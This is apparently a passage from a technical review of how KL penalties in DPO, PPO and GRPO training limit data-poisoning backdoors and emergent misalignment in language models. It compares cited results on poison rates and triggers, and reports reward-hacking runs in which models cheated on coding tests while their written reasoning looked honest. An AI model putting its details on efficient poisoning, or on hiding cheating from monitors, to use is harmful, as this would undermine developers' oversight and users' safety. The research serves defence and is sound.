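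The table gives results after five passes through the data, taken from *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024), the longer version of the paper. A reward model trained on clean data scored responses with and without the trigger, and each figure is the gap between the two scores. A larger gap means a stronger backdoor.

| Model | Random pairs, 0.5% | Selected pairs, 0.5% | Random pairs, 4% | Selected pairs, 4% |
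|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.08 | 2.46 | 3.02 | 5.55 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.14 | 1.62 | 3.01 | 6.22 |
| Gemma 7B | −0.12 | 2.49 | 5.25 | 5.98 |

Poisoning 0.5% of the pairs at random had almost no effect. When the 0.5% was selected for influence, it had about 80% of the effect of 4% random poison on Llama 2, and about half on Mistral and Gemma. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, GPT-4 scored Llama 2's responses 3.42 with 0.5% selected poison and 3.43 with 4% random poison. Saying that 0.5% was enough is therefore fair for Llama 2 but overstates the result for Mistral and Gemma.

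The comparison with PPO is also uneven, because it sets selected poison in DPO against random poison in PPO. With random poison, DPO also needed 4% to 5%. When Pathmanathan and colleagues compared the two methods directly at 10% random poison and β = 0.1, the attack affected them about equally, as theory would predict, since both aim at the same penalized optimum. Selecting the pairs does seem to help the attack more against DPO than against PPO. Rando and Tramèr tried choosing pairs by their reward gap against PPO, and the attack didn't become more efficient. Pathmanathan's team suspect that training a separate reward model first makes PPO harder to attack in this way, which would be a benefit of the two-stage design rather than of the KL penalty.

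Selecting pairs also requires the attacker to know a lot about the model, because the most influential pairs differ between models. Among the most influential 0.5% of pairs, Mistral and Gemma had 22% in common, and Llama 2 shared almost none with either.

Without a trigger, the attack was far harder. Even selected pairs had to make up 25% of the data, which had the same effect as 50% random poison. This can easily be explained without the KL penalty. If an attacker reverses a quarter of the labels without a trigger, the other three quarters still teach the model to prefer the harmless response. With a trigger, every pair that contains it favors the harmful response.

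### The sweep over β

DPO has no separate reward, so β works a little differently there than in PPO. For each pair, let Δ be the number of nats by which training has raised the log-odds of the preferred response over the rejected one, compared with the reference model. The loss is

−ln σ(βΔ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

and the strength with which it pushes the two responses apart is β / (1 + exp(βΔ)). Training starts with Δ at zero. The push has dropped to a tenth of its starting strength when βΔ reaches about 2.9. How far the policy has moved by then depends on β:

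| β | Movement Δ | Odds of the preferred response multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 nats | 19 |
| 0.5 | 5.9 nats | About 360 |
| 0.1 | 29 nats | About 6 trillion |

At β = 0.1, the reference model places almost no limit on what a reversed pair can teach. At β = 1, the loss loses most of its force after a modest change. (A smaller β also makes the gradient smaller, but the optimizer in this study, RMSprop, rescales each update by the recent size of the gradient, which mostly cancels that effect.)

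Pathmanathan's team trained Llama 2 7B at several values of β with 4% or 5% of the data poisoned. The backdoor became stronger as β fell, by both GPT-4's ratings and the clean reward model's scores. They attribute this to a lower β letting the model move further from the base model. The reward-model measure is the gap between the scores of triggered and untriggered responses, so it could widen only because a lower β makes the untriggered responses safer. GPT-4 rated the responses directly, which avoids that problem.

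This is direct evidence that the anchor affects poisoning, but the study covers only one model and plots the effect without tabulating its size. In DPO, β also controls how far every clean pair moves the policy. The sweep doesn't measure how much ordinary learning is lost at each value, so a developer can't tell whether a β that contained the backdoor would have left a useful model. Because DPO learns from a fixed set of responses, the sweep also doesn't test a penalty on responses that the policy samples itself.

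Longer training also strengthened the backdoor, which fits the same formula. When every triggered pair favors the harmful response, the gradient toward that response never reaches zero at any β, so raising β and training for less time can have similar effects.

### Poison rate and training method in PoisonBench

Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *POISONBENCH*, tested 22 models, mostly with DPO. One of their attacks tries to make a model mention a chosen name, such as Tesla or Starbucks, when a trigger appears. They poisoned 3% of 160,800 pairs, a rate they took from *Best-of-Venom*. The poison increased the share of triggered responses that mentioned the name. Averaged over four names, the increase was 0.7 percentage points in Yi-1.5-9B and 82 points in Qwen-1.5-14B. Model size didn't explain the difference, since larger models were more vulnerable in some families and less vulnerable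 in others. A penalty of the same form was present throughout, so the choice of starting model can matter much more than whether there is a reference.

They also varied the poison rate from 0.01% to 5% and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of how often the name appeared. For Llama-3-8B and the name Tesla, the fit is

ln(frequency) = 143.37 × rate − 7.41

with the rate as a fraction, so each extra percentage point of poison multiplies the frequency by about 4.2. At 3% the formula gives 4.5%, reasonably close to the 5.6-point increase in the main experiment.

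A KL penalty would produce roughly this kind of line. At the penalized optimum, the log-odds of a behavior rise by its bonus divided by β, and for a rare behavior the log-odds are nearly the same as the log of the frequency. If the learned bonus grows in proportion to the poison rate, the log of the frequency should therefore rise in a straight line, with a slope that halves when β doubles. With β doubled, each point of poison would multiply the frequency by about 2 instead of 4.2. Nobody can check this from the published results, because the paper's table of training settings omits DPO's β. Repeating the experiment at two values of β would be a simple test of the theory.

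The line can't hold at high frequencies. For Llama-3-8B and the name Trump, the formula predicts that 3% poison would put the name in 188% of responses, while the measured increase was 86 points. That fit was also the poorest of the six, with an R² of 0.71. Fitting a line to the log-odds would avoid impossible values. At a poison rate of 0.1%, or about 160 pairs, the Tesla formula predicts a relative increase of only 15%, from about 0.06% of responses to 0.07%. For such small amounts, the fit doesn't support Fu and colleagues' conclusion that even a minimal amount of poison can substantially change a model.

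A second experiment comes closer to removing the reference model. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B with five preference-learning methods on data meant to make it less helpful or less harmless when a trigger appeared. Two of the methods, SimPO and SLiC-HF, have no reference model in their objective. The attack score in the table is the drop in the targeted quality on triggered prompts, compared with a clean model. The stealth score is 100 when the poisoned model behaves like the clean one on prompts without the trigger.

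| Method | Reference model in the objective | Attack score | Stealth score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Yes | 30.0 | 93.5 |
| rDPO | Yes | 28.6 | 95.1 |
| IPO | Yes | 22.7 | 88.4 |
| SimPO | No | 27.6 | 95.7 |
| SLiC-HF | No | 28.4 | 95.4 |

The two methods without a reference were no more vulnerable than DPO. This doesn't show that a reference model gives no protection against poisoning, because a weakly anchored DPO would give the same result. If β was near the common value of 0.1, the reference hardly limited how far a triggered pair could move the policy, so removing it would change little. All five runs also limited movement in other ways. SLiC-HF, for example, stops separating a pair once it reaches a set margin, and it also trains directly on the preferred responses.

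IPO was the most resistant. It trains the log-ratio gap Δ toward a fixed target instead of letting it grow, so in principle it sets how far each pair should move the policy from the reference. Fu's team attribute its resistance partly to less overfitting, which is nearly the same explanation. However, IPO also had the lowest stealth score, meaning its behavior without the trigger differed most from the clean model's. The gap of about seven points suggests a benefit but doesn't establish one, because the experiment used one model and no repeated runs.

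Fu's team also moved the poison from preference learning to supervised fine-tuning, which has no reference model. Average attack success for inserted names rose in all three models they tested.

| Model | Poison in supervised fine-tuning | Poison in DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 86.4% | 3.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 95.3% | 42.5% |
| Qwen-1.5-14B | 96.7% | 81.9% |

The comparison is fairly close because both stages used the same learning rate and, on this dataset, a single pass through the data. But supervised fine-tuning also trains directly on examples of the desired text, while DPO learns only which of two responses is preferred. The gap could come from DPO's anchor to the reference model, from this difference in training signal, or from both.

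### Poisoned tasks with verifiable rewards

Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, trained five models with GRPO on math, science or coding tasks and added 200 poisoned tasks, about 2% of the training data on average. On the poisoned tasks, responses that refuse a harmful request fail and responses that comply can pass, so harmful responses score higher on average, which makes this a rewarded poison. The training is otherwise ordinary RLVR, and the attacker does not alter the verifier.

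The table gives the results for the math runs. An attack on a prompt counts as successful if at least one of eight responses is harmful.

| Model | Attack success before training | After clean training | After poisoned training | Math accuracy, clean | Math accuracy, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 12.1% | 13.5% | 74.4% | 62.1% | 63.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.9% | 15.6% | 67.1% | 64.7% | 65.0% |
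| Qwen2.5-14B | 10.1% | 11.2% | 64.3% | 68.5% | 68.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 24.6% | 25.7% | 73.2% | 21.3% | 21.2% |
| Llama3-8B | 9.0% | 10.7% | 75.7% | 37.9% | 38.1% |

Math scores alone would not have revealed the poisoning to a developer. Safety without the trigger was also nearly the same, with Qwen2.5-7B scoring 33.2 on a combined safety measure after poisoned training and 33.5 after clean training. The paper's summary gives the average rise in harmful responses as 73%, but its table shows an average rise of about 55 points across the three kinds of task, from 14% to 69%.

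A success requires only one harmful response in eight, so these rates overstate how often a single response is harmful. The paper reports that Qwen2.5-7B's mean score for harmful behavior rose from 0.05 to 0.35. If that score is the share of harmful responses, most responses were harmless even with the trigger. Without a KL penalty, the highest-reward policy would never refuse on the poisoned tasks, so the run stopped well short of the optimum. The models saw each poisoned task five times and wrote eight responses each time, for a total of 8,000 responses.

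Attack success stayed about the same when Guo and colleagues changed the number of clean tasks but kept the number of poisoned ones fixed. A fixed KL penalty also has the same effect however rare the trigger is, so a developer can't rely on adding clean tasks to dilute the poisoned ones.

It isn't clear whether these runs had a KL penalty. The paper's objective has no KL term, and the appendix lists no penalty coefficient for GRPO or PPO. The team used the verl library, in which Han and colleagues ran GRPO with a KL coefficient β of 0.001. If Guo's runs had a similarly small penalty, it didn't prevent the attack. If they had none, the results show what happens without a penalty, the usual setup in reasoning recipes, but not how much one would have helped.

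### Why was RLHF the hardest to backdoor?

Guo's team also compared three ways of installing a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests. Supervised fine-tuning was the most efficient, and about 50 poisoned examples had as much effect as 200 tasks did with RLVR. Attack success was lowest with RLHF. This ordering is consistent with the penalty limiting poisoning, since standard RLHF has one and supervised fine-tuning doesn't, but the three setups also differed in almost everything else.

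The RLHF attack reversed the labels on 5% of a harmlessness dataset, trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on the result, and then trained the policy against that reward model with PPO. The supervised attack trained the model on harmful requests paired with harmful answers. The RLVR attack used a different trigger from the other two, and the choice of trigger alone can determine whether an attack succeeds. In one of Fu's experiments, changing only the trigger, and not the poison rate or the loss, raised Llama-3-8B's attack success from 5% to 97%.

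Guo and colleagues explain the RLHF result by arguing that the attack must poison both the reward model and the data, and that even then the signal is too weak to change the policy. At the optimum, the policy's shift depends on the reward gap divided by β, so a weak signal and a strong penalty aren't really competing explanations. Raising the harmful share from 5% to 35% multiplies its odds by about 10, which requires a reward gap of about 2.3β. A reward model that favored harmful responses by 0.1 would cause that increase only if β were below about 0.04. On the poisoned math tasks, a refusal earns 0, and a response that complies might pass about 60% of the time, roughly Qwen2.5-7B's ordinary accuracy. The resulting gap of 0.6 would be enough for the same increase at any β up to about 0.26.

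Noise in the reward model could also contribute. A verifier gives the same verdict every time, while a reward model trained on a mixture of clean and reversed labels will sometimes score a triggered refusal above a harmful answer. Errors unrelated to harmfulness don't change the optimum, but they make the gap harder to learn from limited samples. Errors that sometimes reverse the ranking also shrink the gap. If a verifier flipped its verdict on a random 20% of responses, the gap of 0.6 would fall to 0.36.

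The starting rate of harmful responses could also matter, because reinforcement learning can't reward responses the policy never samples. If a model complies with a triggered request once in 10,000 attempts, a sample of 8,000 responses has about a 55% chance of including a harmful one, while at a starting rate of 5% it would include about 400. A difference in starting rates between the RLVR and RLHF attacks could therefore produce the ordering even if the penalty played no part.

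Two more runs would separate most of these explanations. The first would repeat the RLHF attack with β at zero. If attack success stayed low, the penalty wasn't the main obstacle. The second would keep the RLVR tasks but add a KL penalty as strong as the one in the PPO run. If attack success stayed high, the exact verifier and its larger reward gap would be the likelier cause.

### An experiment that would isolate the penalty

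None of the attack experiments described here isolates the effect of a KL penalty on a poison during reinforcement learning. Pathmanathan's sweep comes closest, but in DPO the same coefficient also controls how strongly the model learns everything else. Comparisons between training methods don't isolate it either, because the reward, data and trigger all change at once.

A cleaner experiment would keep one poison and one starting model and vary only the penalty. The poisoned behavior should be harmless, so that researchers can publish everything, and easy to count automatically, such as a particular closing phrase. Suppose the starting model shows the behavior in 5% of its responses to poisoned tasks, and the behavior raises the reward on those tasks by 0.6, about the gap estimated for Guo's math tasks. The researchers would mix 200 poisoned tasks with 8,000 ordinary ones and train separately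 with no penalty, with the reverse KL (the log-ratio subtracted from the reward) and with the forward KL (GRPO's loss term), testing each KL at several values of β. The table gives the predicted share of poisoned-task responses that show the behavior once training settles, assuming raw rewards and that a single token decides the behavior.

| β | Reverse KL | GRPO's forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
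| 0.05 | Over 99.9% | 92% |
| 0.2 | 51% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 15% | 30% |
| 1 | 9% | 11% |
| 2 | 7% | 7% |

At Open Instruct's β of 0.05, neither direction of the KL would hold back this poison. The two directions differ most when β is between 0.2 and 0.5, so a sweep limited to the values developers normally choose would miss the region where the penalty starts to work. With a smaller bonus, that region shifts to lower values of β. For a bonus of 0.1 and a β of 0.05, the predictions are 28% under the reverse KL and 55% under the forward KL. A second sweep with that bonus would test whether the ratio of bonus to β determines the outcome.

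The runs would have to continue until the share of responses showing the behavior stops changing. In Guo's experiment, training ended before the backdoor had spread to most responses, which was too early to tell a slowly spreading poison from a contained one. Each setting would also need several random seeds and a count of how often the behavior appeared in the first few batches, because if it never appeared, the penalty would seem to have worked.

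The researchers would also need to record the pass rate on the ordinary tasks. In theory, a reverse-KL penalty with β = 1 that held the poison to 9% would still let the pass rate on an ordinary task rise from 60% to 80%. In practice the pass rate may rise less, as Liu and colleagues' results at β = 0.5 suggest. Plotting the share of poisoned responses against the pass rate, with one point for each β, would show how much performance a developer gives up for each reduction in the backdoor and allow a fair comparison between the two KL directions.

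Finally, the researchers should repeat the forward-KL runs with standardized advantages, which the GRPO formula in Guo's paper uses. With pass-or-fail rewards, standardizing makes a β of 0.5 act like 0.25 or less, so the predicted share would rise from 30% to about 60% or more. If the measured shares rose by that much, a developer running standard GRPO would need at least twice the β the theory recommends for raw rewards.

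## Does the penalty protect behavior outside the training task?

A developer who trains a model on programming tasks also wants it to behave well when a user asks for legal advice. The penalty doesn't measure that behavior but can still affect it, because the model uses the same weights for every prompt. The best evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning, where a penalty on the training examples sharply reduced misbehavior elsewhere. The penalty also slowed learning on the training task, and it seems to have worked only while it was applied.

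### What links one prompt to another

In the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the penalized objective is an average over prompts from a training set, so a policy's behavior on any other prompt doesn't affect its score.

In a simplified model where prompts share weights, the log-odds of importing the package on a given prompt are a weighted sum of that prompt's features. Training moves the weights along the features of the training prompts, which also shifts the log-odds on any other prompt with similar features. Suppose the import rate starts at 0.1% everywhere, and the log-odds on some other prompt move 0.8 times as far as on the training prompts. If training shifts the log-odds on the training prompts by 4, the package reaches 5.2% of programs there and 2.4% on the other prompt. If a penalty halves the shift, the rates are 0.7% and 0.5%. The penalty therefore protects the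 other prompt even though nothing is measured there. However, it doesn't limit a change in the weights that affects only features the training prompts lack.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found a similar link in real models. After language models were fine-tuned on narrow sets of bad answers, their internal activations on the training prompts and on unrelated evaluation questions had shifted in similar directions. The shifts were more alike where the activations for the two sets of prompts had overlapped more before training. Activations from before fine-tuning also explained 20% to 50% of the variation in how misaligned the answers to individual questions later became, so a developer could partly predict which prompts are more exposed.

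### A KL penalty against emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehavior that appears after a developer fine-tunes a model on narrow bad data. For example, a model trained to write code with hidden vulnerabilities may suggest self-harm when someone asks an everyday lifestyle question.

The closest available test of whether a penalty protects behavior outside the training task comes from *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026), as described in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026). A KL penalty toward the original model suppressed the spread of misalignment, but a small amount of further training without the penalty brought it back. Soligo's team argue that misalignment spreads because general misalignment takes a smaller change to the weights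 than misalignment in one domain, and is a more stable solution.

That result fits their explanation. The penalty kept training away from the easier, general solution without making that solution harder to reach after the penalty was removed. A developer who applies a penalty and then sells fine-tuning access to customers could lose the protection in the first run without the penalty.

Kaczér's team compared the penalty with other defenses that a company offering fine-tuning could apply. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets of subtly harmful answers about insecure code, law, medicine and security, each with 5,400 examples. They measured broad misalignment with 24 variants of eight open-ended questions, and narrow misalignment with 30 unseen questions from the dataset's domain. A response counted as misaligned if GPT-4o-mini scored its alignment below 30 out of 100 and its coherence above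 50.

They computed the KL divergence on the training examples, so the broad questions never incurred a penalty. The coefficient weighs the divergence against the supervised training loss, which means its values aren't comparable with β. The other defenses were:

- a penalty on the distance between the two models' internal activations
- *persona vectors*, which add an "evil" direction to the activations during training, so that the weights have less need to move that way
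- *inoculation prompting*, which tells the model during training that it is an evil assistant
- extra training data with harmless requests and good answers, amounting to 5% of the dataset

The table gives averages over the four datasets, as percentages of responses. Incoherent answers are those to the broad questions.

| Defense | Broad misalignment | Narrow misalignment | Incoherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
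| None | 18.8 | 35.7 | 18.1 |
| KL penalty, 0.03 | 10.7 | 34.4 | 3.7 |
| KL penalty, 0.1 | 1.7 | 19.3 | 1.2 |
| KL penalty, 0.3 | Under 0.1 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Activation distance | 18.8 | 36.0 | 17.8 |
| Persona vectors | 0.8 | 22.8 | 4.1 |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5 | 34.6 | 14.0 |
| Random safe data | 2.2 | 35.5 | 18.5 |
| Selected safe data | 1.0 | 36.3 | 13.4 |
| Safe requests answered by the original model | 2.4 | 37.2 | 12.9 |

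The narrow column shows how well the model learned what its training data taught. Kaczér and colleagues count a high figure there as a success, because a customer may have a legitimate reason to train on unusual material. When the data is poisoned, a defender wants a low figure.

The KL penalty also reduced misalignment on prompts where it was not computed. At a coefficient of 0.03, broad misalignment fell by more than 40%, while narrow misalignment hardly changed. At 0.1, broad misalignment fell by about 91% and narrow misalignment by 46%. In log-odds, the broad shift shrank by about 45% and the narrow shift by about 22%, so the penalty protected other prompts better than the simplified model predicts. At 0.3, broad misalignment almost disappeared, but the model had learned little from its training data. A 32-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern at 0.1, with broad misalignment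 falling from 30.3% to 2.8% and narrow misalignment from 44.4% to 18.7%.

Each figure comes from a single run, and the measurement is disputed. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that rates of emergent misalignment for the same outputs change substantially with the judge or threshold, and that these rates don't distinguish misalignment from a general loss of capability. A loss of capability probably doesn't explain the KL result, because the penalized models gave far fewer incoherent answers. A different judge could still change the size of the effect.

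The results for added data may be misleading for a different reason. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes experiments in which a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost immediately, largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. When the researchers equalized the lengths, the models cycled repeatedly between misalignment and realignment. Kaczér's safe answers may also have differed in length from the harmful ones, which could make the added data look more protective than it is. The KL penalty avoids this problem because it adds no examples.

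### The cost to ordinary learning

The same paper tests whether each defense interferes with harmless tasks. In one task, OpSwap, the model must simplify arithmetic expressions with the operators' meanings changed. In the first altered version, plus means multiply and multiply means plus, so (4 + 2) × (4 ÷ 2) − 2 becomes 8 + 2 − 2, or 8. The task is useless, but it requires behavior that the original model gives very low probability.

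| Percentage correct | Usual operators | Altered, version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40.8 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 37.0 | 30.0 | 34.3 | 37.7 |
| With KL penalty | 48.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| With selected safe data | 37.1 | 36.1 | 32.5 | 38.5 |

With the KL penalty, the model learned none of the altered versions. The other defenses did little or no damage.

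A coefficient of 0.1 should not cause a failure this complete. Suppose the original model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.1%. If the loss and the penalty are both averaged per token, minimizing their weighted sum raises that probability to about 97% under the reverse KL and 91% under the forward KL. An answer that needed ten such tokens would still be correct more than a third of the time. Either training stopped well short of the optimum, or the code gave the penalty more weight than the coefficient suggests, for example by summing the divergence over tokens while averaging the loss. In the second case, the protection against broad misalignment also came from a stronger penalty than the stated one.

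The penalty did better on a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers that post-training data rarely includes. The original model scored zero, ordinary fine-tuning reached 41.6%, and fine-tuning with the KL penalty reached 44.6%, so the penalty doesn't block all unfamiliar learning. The results may differ because OpSwap contradicts predictions the model already makes with confidence, whereas Faroese mostly fills a gap.

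### What carries over to reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning also updates shared weights, but it can only reward responses that the policy samples. *RL's Razor* found that, even without a penalty, reinforcement learning ends closer to the starting model than supervised fine-tuning does. It may therefore change behavior outside the training task less, leaving less for a penalty to prevent.

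Kaczér's team ran one reinforcement learning experiment, training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on grade-school math with GRPO. Accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.7% without a KL penalty. It reached 87.7% with β at 0.1 and 78.3% with β at 0.3, but fell to 61.3% with β at 1. Persona vectors, one of the best defenses in supervised fine-tuning, left accuracy at 66.0% or cut it to 38.3%, depending on their strength. Alternating reinforcement learning with supervised batches of safe data didn't reduce accuracy, which reached 91.3% with 5% safe data and 93.7% with 20%. The team didn't measure misalignment in these runs, so the experiment doesn't show whether any of the defenses reduced it.

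Hong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *APO*, provide evidence of a benefit in reinforcement learning, though for capability rather than safety. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model that reads images, using GRPO with and without the KL penalty on 20,000 problems, mostly from mathematics and science. On MathVista, a test of visual reasoning, training raised the score from 57.8 to 64.1 without the penalty and to 60.5 with it. On a second reasoning test, the model scored 38.9 without the penalty and 37.5 with it. But the model trained with the penalty did consistently better on general image-understanding benchmarks, according to a chart that gives no exact figures. The unpenalized model learned faster at first, then lost some of its reasoning ability as training continued.

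General benchmarks wouldn't reveal a newly acquired preference for one package, but Hong's team shows that a penalty computed on training prompts can affect results on other prompts during reinforcement learning too.

Their remedy for the loss in reasoning would worry a defender. They reduce the penalty on correct answers when most of the group of sampled answers is wrong. If *d* is the share of wrong answers, the penalty on a correct answer becomes

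β × ( 1 − exp( e × (d − 1) ) ), where e is about 2.718

With eight answers, a correct one keeps 87% of the penalty if two of the others are wrong, and 29% if all seven are wrong. The change raised the MathVista score to 66.1, above both ordinary versions. But the penalty would be weakest against an attacker who supplied hard tasks, where a feature of the rare successes can spread most.

Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, tested the penalty on misalignment that arises during reinforcement learning. Working at the UK AI Security Institute, they tried to reproduce an Anthropic result in which models that learned to cheat on coding tests then misbehaved elsewhere. They trained four open models on tasks with exploitable tests, described the exploits in the prompt, and told the models not to use them. All four learned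 to cheat under most of the three penalty values tested (0, 0.005 and 0.02).

Results on broad misalignment were inconsistent. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, the misalignment rate averaged 4.0% across the tests with no penalty and 4.3% with β at 0.02. In a sweep of β up to 0.1 on the 32-billion-parameter Olmo, lower values led to faster cheating and some misalignment. With few repeated runs and such low rates, the experiments can't show whether the penalty limited broad misalignment, but they suggest that a penalty of 0.02 gives little protection when the reward favors cheating.

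With the penalty's β at 0.02, both Olmo models more often wrote reasoning that tried to solve the problem honestly and then gave an answer that cheated. Golechha and colleagues caution that they haven't repeated this with enough random seeds. They suggest that cheating that doesn't appear in the reasoning may reflect memorization, which could also explain the lower misalignment in penalized runs.

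Another possible explanation is that GRPO's usual KL term ignores how a token affects later ones. The term penalizes a sentence announcing a plan to cheat, since the reference model would rarely write it, but doesn't account for how that sentence makes the cheating code that follows more likely under the reference model. If this explanation is right, the penalty kept the unscored reasoning looking normal while the rewarded behavior changed, which removed evidence that a developer could have used to spot the cheating.

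### Which prompts the penalty would need to cover

The most direct protection is to compute the penalty on prompts from outside the task as well. If a developer adds ordinary user questions to each training batch and gives the answers no reward, the objective on those questions contains only the KL penalty. The best policy then matches the reference model exactly on those questions at any positive β.

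Kaczér's experiments include a close equivalent. For the last row of the table of defenses, the researchers had the original model answer harmless requests and mixed the answers into the training data. Training on a reference model's own answers minimizes the forward KL from the reference on those prompts. With 5% extra data, broad misalignment fell from 18.8% to 2.4%, and the model learned its narrow task as well as it did without a defense. With 50% extra, broad misalignment fell to 0.5%. The KL penalty on the training examples achieved similar protection only by cutting narrow learning in half.

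In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared seven methods for preventing this kind of spread with limited alignment data. A simple KL penalty computed on that data beat more sophisticated methods, though the team, too, found a consistent trade-off between capability and alignment. Simply mixing the alignment data into training was not enough. This seems to conflict with Kaczér's results, but the amount of data may explain the difference. In Kaczér's runs, adding 1% random safe data, about 54 examples, still left broad misalignment at 10.1%. A KL penalty also gets more information from each example, because it compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next token instead of only the one in the text.

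How well the penalty protects against a poison depends on which model generates the answers to the added prompts. Saved answers from the reference model take little compute to use, but they give the forward KL, which responds weakly to new behavior. The reverse KL requires sampling fresh answers from the policy. If a fifth of the sampled answers go to prompts with no reward, a fifth of the sampling compute does not train the model on its task.

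The developer also has to choose the prompts. Kaczér selected safe data by scoring each example on how much worse deliberately misaligned models predicted it than an aligned model did. On the insecure-code dataset, this reduced broad misalignment from 4.0% to 0.3%, even though the misaligned models had been trained only on the other domains. But the scoring requires a model that already shows the unwanted behavior, and a developer facing an unknown poison doesn't have one. Without such a model, a developer could use the activation overlap that Zhang and colleagues measured. They could pick the user questions whose activations overlap most with those of the training tasks, since training is likely to affect them most.

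Applying the KL penalty to a wider set of prompts protects against behavior that spreads from the training task to other prompts. It protects much less against a backdoor, because ordinary user questions won't contain the backdoor's trigger.

An experiment could separate the two ways a penalty might help. Researchers would train a model on coding tasks with a small reward bonus for a harmless closing phrase that could end any kind of answer. They would compare four settings: no penalty, a penalty on the coding prompts, a penalty on general questions, and a penalty on both. They would count the phrase in new coding tasks, in new general questions, and in a subject such as medicine that was left out of the penalized questions. With 5,000 answers in each group, a rise from 1% to 2% would mean about 50 more occurrences, compared with a sampling error of about 7 at the 1% rate.

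The comparison has to hold the phrase's rate on coding tasks equal across settings, because a strong penalty can lower the rate elsewhere just by preventing the model from learning the phrase. If coverage matters, the penalty on general questions should lower the phrase's rate there without lowering it on coding tasks. The medical questions would show whether the protection extends to a subject the penalty didn't cover. The researchers would then remove the penalty, keep the bonus, and continue each run briefly. If Soligo's result holds for reinforcement learning, the phrase would soon reappear in general answers, and a developer would have to keep the penalty on through every later stage of training.
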